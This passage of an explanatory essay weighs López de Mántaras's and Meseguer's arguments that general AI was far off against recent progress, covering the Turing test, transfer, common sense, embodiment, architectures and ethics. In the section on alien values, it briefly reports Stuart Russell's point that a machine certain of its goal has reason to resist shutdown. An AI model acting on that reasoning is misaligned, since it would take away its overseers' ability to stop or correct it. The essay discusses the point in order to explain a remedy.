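| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

When the models were given a persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the actual humans, and LLaMa about as often. Without a persona, both models were judged human well under half the time, but interrogators still identified them correctly less than 70% of the time, as Turing had predicted. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations.

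The pass is real, but the lowest results in the table show that the score has little to do with intelligence. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, a far more capable program. Bergen attributes the successful models' wins to their making mistakes as a human would, and he thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Jones calls it a game about lying. The study therefore refutes López de Mántaras's statement that no program had passed, but supports his complaint about deception.

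Passing the Turing test would not settle the argument over Searle's Chinese room, because Searle assumes from the start that the room gives perfect answers. Only someone who thinks behaviour is all that matters, regardless of the inner mechanism, will count a pass as some evidence of thought.

Jones and Bergen's participants were in the United States and chatted in English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) extends the result to Finland and Finnish, a language with far less text for models to learn from, but notes that other versions of the test have had different results. In one, where the interrogators were rock climbers, the model got the sport's facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about its physical side.

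## Why the authors held general intelligence to be far off

The publisher's description, reprinted by Casa del Libro, describes general AI as comparable in difficulty to explaining the origin of life, but gives no reasons or date. López de Mántaras gave his reasons in the 2018 lecture, saying that sixty years of research had produced very impressive specialised systems but practically no progress towards general AI. Meseguer has been more cautious about forecasts and may not have shared all of these reasons.

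### Transfer between tasks

One reason was that success in one domain doesn't carry over to another, as with the chess program that can't play draughts. In his 2020 magazine article, López de Mántaras gave a stronger example. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. But it had to train a separate network from scratch for each game, so nothing it learned from chess helped it with shogi.

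In *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022), López de Mántaras added the problem of catastrophic forgetting. If engineers train a network that plays Go to tell cats from dogs, it learns the new task but can no longer play, because the training changes the same weights that held its skill at Go. Retraining it on Go then makes it lose the ability to tell cats from dogs.

His own group had some success with transfer. In work from 2015, they taught one robot to balance a double inverted pendulum, two hinged rods standing on end, and passed on what it had learned to a second robot that was learning to walk. The second robot learned much faster with this help than without it. In 2020 he still considered such results preliminary.

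The claim that each AI system can do only one thing is now out of date. A single language model can translate a contract, write software and play both chess and draughts. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues introduced a rough measure of this breadth. They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026 the figure had risen to 41.3%, for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

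A model that can do two fifths of such varied projects to a professional standard is too broad to count as specific AI in López de Mántaras's sense. It still isn't fully general, since it fails at more than half of them, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as computer files.

Breadth is also not quite the same as transfer. A chess player can pick up draughts in minutes, whereas a model that plays both has probably trained on thousands of games of each. A game invented after training would be a fairer test. Language models can often play such a game from a page of rules, which is the kind of transfer he had in mind. But their weights usually stay the same as they play, and unless they save notes, they have to start again in the next conversation. In the lecture, he said that a general AI would have to keep learning throughout its existence, and current models only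 partly meet this requirement.

### Common sense

López de Mántaras thought that perhaps the most important lesson of AI's history was that the tasks that had seemed hardest, such as diagnosing diseases and playing chess or Go at the highest level, turned out to be relatively easy, while those that had seemed easiest turned out to be the hardest. He attributed this to machines' lack of common-sense knowledge, the everyday understanding of objects, people and situations that humans gain from experience. For example, a child knows that you move a toy train by pulling its string, not by pushing it, and that a glass fits in a cupboard but not the reverse. There are millions of such facts, and people seldom write them down.

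In 2020 López de Mántaras illustrated the problem with a story. Juan has no cash. On Friday after dinner, he takes his card to the only cash machine in his village, which is out of order and swallows the card. On the way home he meets a friend. They go to the bar for a beer, have more than one, and Juan gets home tipsy. Any reader can work out that Juan got no money from the machine, that his friend paid or the bar gave him credit, and that he couldn't get the card back before Monday, though the story doesn't state any of this. López de Mántaras wrote that no language system of the time could make these inferences.

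Language models can now make these inferences. If asked who paid for the beers, a current model will answer that it was probably the friend and explain why. The story has become a poor test because it and its answers have been online for years, but models also cope with new stories of this kind. López de Mántaras could reply that a right answer doesn't prove understanding, which is Searle's point about the Chinese room. But he claimed in 2020 that machines couldn't draw the inferences at all, and that limitation has turned out to be temporary.

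He also argued, following the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Adnan Darwiche, that deep learning finds correlations but not causes. For example, data on sunrises and cockcrows don't show which causes the other. A language model can give the right answer, but only because people have written it down. To discover a new cause, it helps to intervene, for example by stopping the cock from crowing and checking whether the sun still rises. AI agents that run their own experiments can do this, so the objection applies more to learning from fixed data than to AI in general.

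The recent proofs in mathematics fit the lesson about easy and hard tasks surprisingly well. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few problems had seemed harder, but this one is formal and doesn't require knowledge of everyday objects. The proof is harder to reconcile with López de Mántaras's claim in 2022 that deep-learning systems can only detect patterns in enormous amounts of data. If the steps of a new proof count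 as a pattern, being limited to patterns is only a minor limitation.

López de Mántaras's complaint about measurement has held up better. In his 2024 book, he cited a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that found serious gaps in existing tests of common sense. He concluded that there was no reliable way to measure how much common sense AI systems had. This counts against confident claims on both sides, including his own claim that they had none.

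### The need for a body

López de Mántaras thought that machines lacked common sense because they lacked bodies. His argument in the lecture runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires common-sense knowledge.
2. People get this knowledge by interacting with their surroundings, which takes a body with senses and the ability to move.
3. A programmer's description of the world is no substitute, because its symbols mean nothing to a machine that can't connect them with anything it perceives.
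4. Therefore a machine without a body can't have general intelligence.

López de Mántaras took the argument from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965), Dreyfus compared the field's ultimate goal to the alchemists' hope of turning lead into gold. He argued then that the brain processes information globally and continuously, while a computer applies rules to a finite set of data. This is not very convincing, since computers can approximate continuous processes closely, as they do in weather forecasts. Later, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus argued that human intelligence depends on the body, including our needs, desires, pleasures and pains and the way we move, and that AI would have to model all of this. As López de Mántaras reads him, Dreyfus didn't completely rule out strong AI, only reaching it with symbolic programs that have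 no body.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in 1991, arguing that an agent doesn't need an internal representation of its surroundings because the world is its own best model. A robot that has to avoid a chair can look at the chair again. Some years later Brooks admitted that many situations do require an internal representation. For example, a robot sent to fetch keys from another room can't see them when it sets off. López de Mántaras agreed with Brooks's later view and wanted robots with both a body and internal representations.

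He hoped that such robots might develop in stages, as children do in the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory. In 2015, researchers at his institute let iCub, a humanoid robot, try out a virtual piano keyboard. It learned which finger positions produced which notes, and could then reproduce sequences of notes. The robot gained this small piece of causal knowledge by acting, although a keyboard is much simpler than a kitchen.

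Language models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text and images, which is strong evidence against the conclusion that a machine needs a body of its own. There was also evidence from people, since children born with severe paralysis can develop normal intelligence. Moving about in the world therefore can't be strictly necessary, although these children do have senses.

The best defence of the claim is that language models learn from people who have bodies. Somebody had to drop a glass before anyone could write that glasses break. The models' success therefore shows that writing can pass on common sense, but not that common sense could arise without bodies. If this is right, machines should be weakest at things that people rarely put into words, such as how firmly to hold a wet plate. There is some evidence for this, including the Turing test with rock climbers, where the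 model was weakest on the physical side of the sport. However, this defence weakens the claim, because a machine that can learn enough from other people's bodily experience doesn't need a body of its own.

In 2020, López de Mántaras described the difficulties a household robot would face in loading a dishwasher. It would need to tell plates from the phones and newspapers on the same table, find dishes hidden under others in the sink, and judge by sight how fragile each one is. It couldn't practise in a real kitchen without breaking thousands of plates. A simulated kitchen would have to include the physics of every object, and surprises such as a child running in. He wrote that absolutely nobody in AI knew how to solve these problems.

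By 2025 several companies had at least partial solutions. Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, and Physical Intelligence's robots tidied kitchens in homes that were not in their training data, though they made mistakes. Such demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability, because companies choose which ones to publish. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's home robot NEO in October 2025, a person was controlling it remotely, and putting three items in the dishwasher still took about five minutes. So "nobody knows how" was out of date within five years, but at that point robots were much worse at dishes than language models were at software, as his lesson about easy and hard tasks would suggest.

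### Bricks without an architect

AI researchers sometimes compare building a general AI to building a cathedral. Most of the people who worked on the first cathedrals never saw them finished, and many spent their lives making better bricks. In AI, the bricks are algorithms for analysing language, reasoning, planning and learning. López de Mántaras thought the comparison partly right, but pointed out that people built mud huts and houses long before they built cathedrals, and that perfect bricks are useless without a good architecture. He complained that most researchers were improving their own bricks in isolation, and argued that general AI would progress faster with more architects and fewer brickmakers.

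He used "architects" to mean researchers who design cognitive architectures, which are systems that combine the components of intelligence. ACT-R, one of the best known, has one memory for facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and another for if-then rules about what to do. At each step it applies a rule whose condition matches the current situation, which changes the situation for the next step. Hundreds of researchers have used ACT-R, for example to model how people solve equations.

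Another, SOAR, solves problems by working through subgoals. Suppose it has to move two discs, a small one on top of a large one, from one peg to another, with a third peg free. The small disc blocks the large one, so SOAR sets the subgoal of moving the small disc to the free peg. It also stores the solution to reuse in similar problems.

López de Mántaras was right that the components had to come together, but they did so in a way he didn't expect. Developers trained single large networks that handle language, vision and planning to some degree, rather than joining a separate module for each. They then added something closer to an architecture, in the form of software that lets a model save notes, use other programs and check its own work.

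López de Mántaras was closer to right in 2022, when he wrote that more general systems were possible in the medium term and would very probably combine learning from data with logical reasoning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits this prediction, since a neural network helped find it and a program based on formal logic checked every step. But the network also did much of the reasoning, which he had expected the logical part to do.

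### Copying the brain

The last argument was against the singularity, which López de Mántaras described in the lecture as the prediction that artificial superintelligences based on replicas of the brain would surpass human intelligence within about twenty years. He said the prediction had little scientific basis, because the brain is far more complicated than any model of it. Unlike an artificial neuron, a real one has a branching structure with complex electrical and chemical properties, and can receive tens of thousands of connections that differ in position and strength. He added that 90% of the brain's cells are glial cells, which regulate the neurons and communicate with one another, and that no connectionist model included them.

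The 90% is an old textbook figure. Azevedo and colleagues counted the cells in 2009 and found about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. But the argument works almost as well if the share is only half. He was also right to doubt the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

The argument's weakness is that a superintelligence needn't copy the brain, just as an aeroplane needn't flap its wings. Today's language models have become far more capable even though their neurons are still very simple. López de Mántaras himself said in the lecture that programs can reproduce mental functions by processes completely different from the brain's.

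In 2020, López de Mántaras defined the singularity more broadly, as the moment when machines do everything much better than people, including scientific research, and called it science fiction. That hasn't happened, but it no longer looks like science fiction now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The twenty-year prediction he criticised runs until 2038.

### Alien values, weapons and education

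López de Mántaras argued in the lecture that intelligence depends on an agent's body and upbringing, so even a very sophisticated machine would have an intelligence different from ours and alien to human values and needs. He therefore agreed with Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, that no machine should make fully autonomous decisions or give advice that calls for wisdom gained from human experience.

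The word "alien" fits language models less well than the robots he had in mind, because the models learn from human writing and can discuss human values at length. But a machine that can describe our values may not act on them. In 2020 he reported a proposal by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, to address this by making machines uncertain about what people want. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach the goal once it was off, while an unsure machine can take the attempt to switch it off as a sign that it was doing something wrong.

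In the lecture, López de Mántaras said that AI should not be allowed in autonomous weapons, in systems that trade shares in fractions of a second, or in applications that violate privacy. He argued that autonomous weapons could hardly comply with the principles that govern armed conflict. A weapon would have to distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one about to attack, judge how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and keep the number of victims to a minimum. He also argued that, even if machines could one day do all this, it would be shameful to let them decide to kill.

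No ban on autonomous weapons came in time, and in his 2023 article Meseguer described them as a risk that had already become real. A soldier launches a drone without a specific target, and the drone patrols until it identifies something as a target, dives at it and explodes. Manufacturers were advertising such drones online.

López de Mántaras also called for regulation and public education. He wanted people to have a right to a copy of all the personal data they generate and to decide who may use it. European data protection law partly provided for this three months after the lecture. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, but it exempts military systems, so it doesn't cover the weapons he wanted to ban. He said education should start at school and make citizens more critical and better able to assess technological risks, and that science and engineering students should also study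 ethics. He said more about these measures than about how to control a general AI, which makes sense if one thinks general AI is far off.

### What the authors have said since

In 2020, López de Mántaras wrote that he couldn't imagine what advances a general AI with a body would need, or whether it would ever be possible, though he didn't want researchers to give up. He also took a clearer position on Searle than he had in the lecture, writing that time had proved Searle right because Google Translate doesn't understand the texts it translates. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November, he saw no sign that anyone would solve the problem of common sense in the short or medium term.

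López de Mántaras had not changed his mind by January 2024, when he and Brunet treated superhuman AI as a myth in *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?*. They quoted the science writer Michael Shermer's joke that the singularity would probably arrive between 2525 and 9595. They argued that the real problems were manipulation, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, excessive trust in AI and the power of a few technology companies. They also wrote that AI systems don't have intentionality (roughly, purposes and thoughts that are about something) and never will. That claim is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which López de Mántaras insisted that nobody should accept or reject the possibility of intelligent machines before seeing the experimental results.

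López de Mántaras's slides for a 2024 talk, *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?*, still classed all existing AI as specific and described general AI as "the future AI?". In his book of September 2024, he wrote that we were still "very far" from general AI, despite what some people said about generative AI. He must have known about ChatGPT, because the book cites an article from October 2023. He did make one small concession, now writing that a chess program can't play draughts "without extensive redesign and retraining".

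Meseguer was more impressed than López de Mántaras, who held that the machines understand absolutely nothing. In 2023 Meseguer wrote that AI had achieved "a certain capture of semantics", meaning that programs had begun to represent what words and images mean, and that the limits of the new methods were not yet evident. But he did see weaknesses. For example, a network that has to predict how towers of blocks fall might more or less work out Newton's laws from hundreds of thousands of examples, but there was no way to give it the laws at the start. That objection soon became dated, since anyone can now type the laws into a language model's instructions and ask it to write a simulation.

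He took no side on general AI. He wrote that some serious researchers thought it possible in the short term, while others just as serious thought it a chimera. He considered only short-term forecasts reasonable, because nobody fifteen years earlier could have predicted the impact of deep learning. He thought it more realistic to concentrate on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which can do tasks nobody explicitly programmed them for, and he expected more of them in the following years. He was right, and his caution has held up better than López de Mántaras's confidence, partly because he predicted so little.
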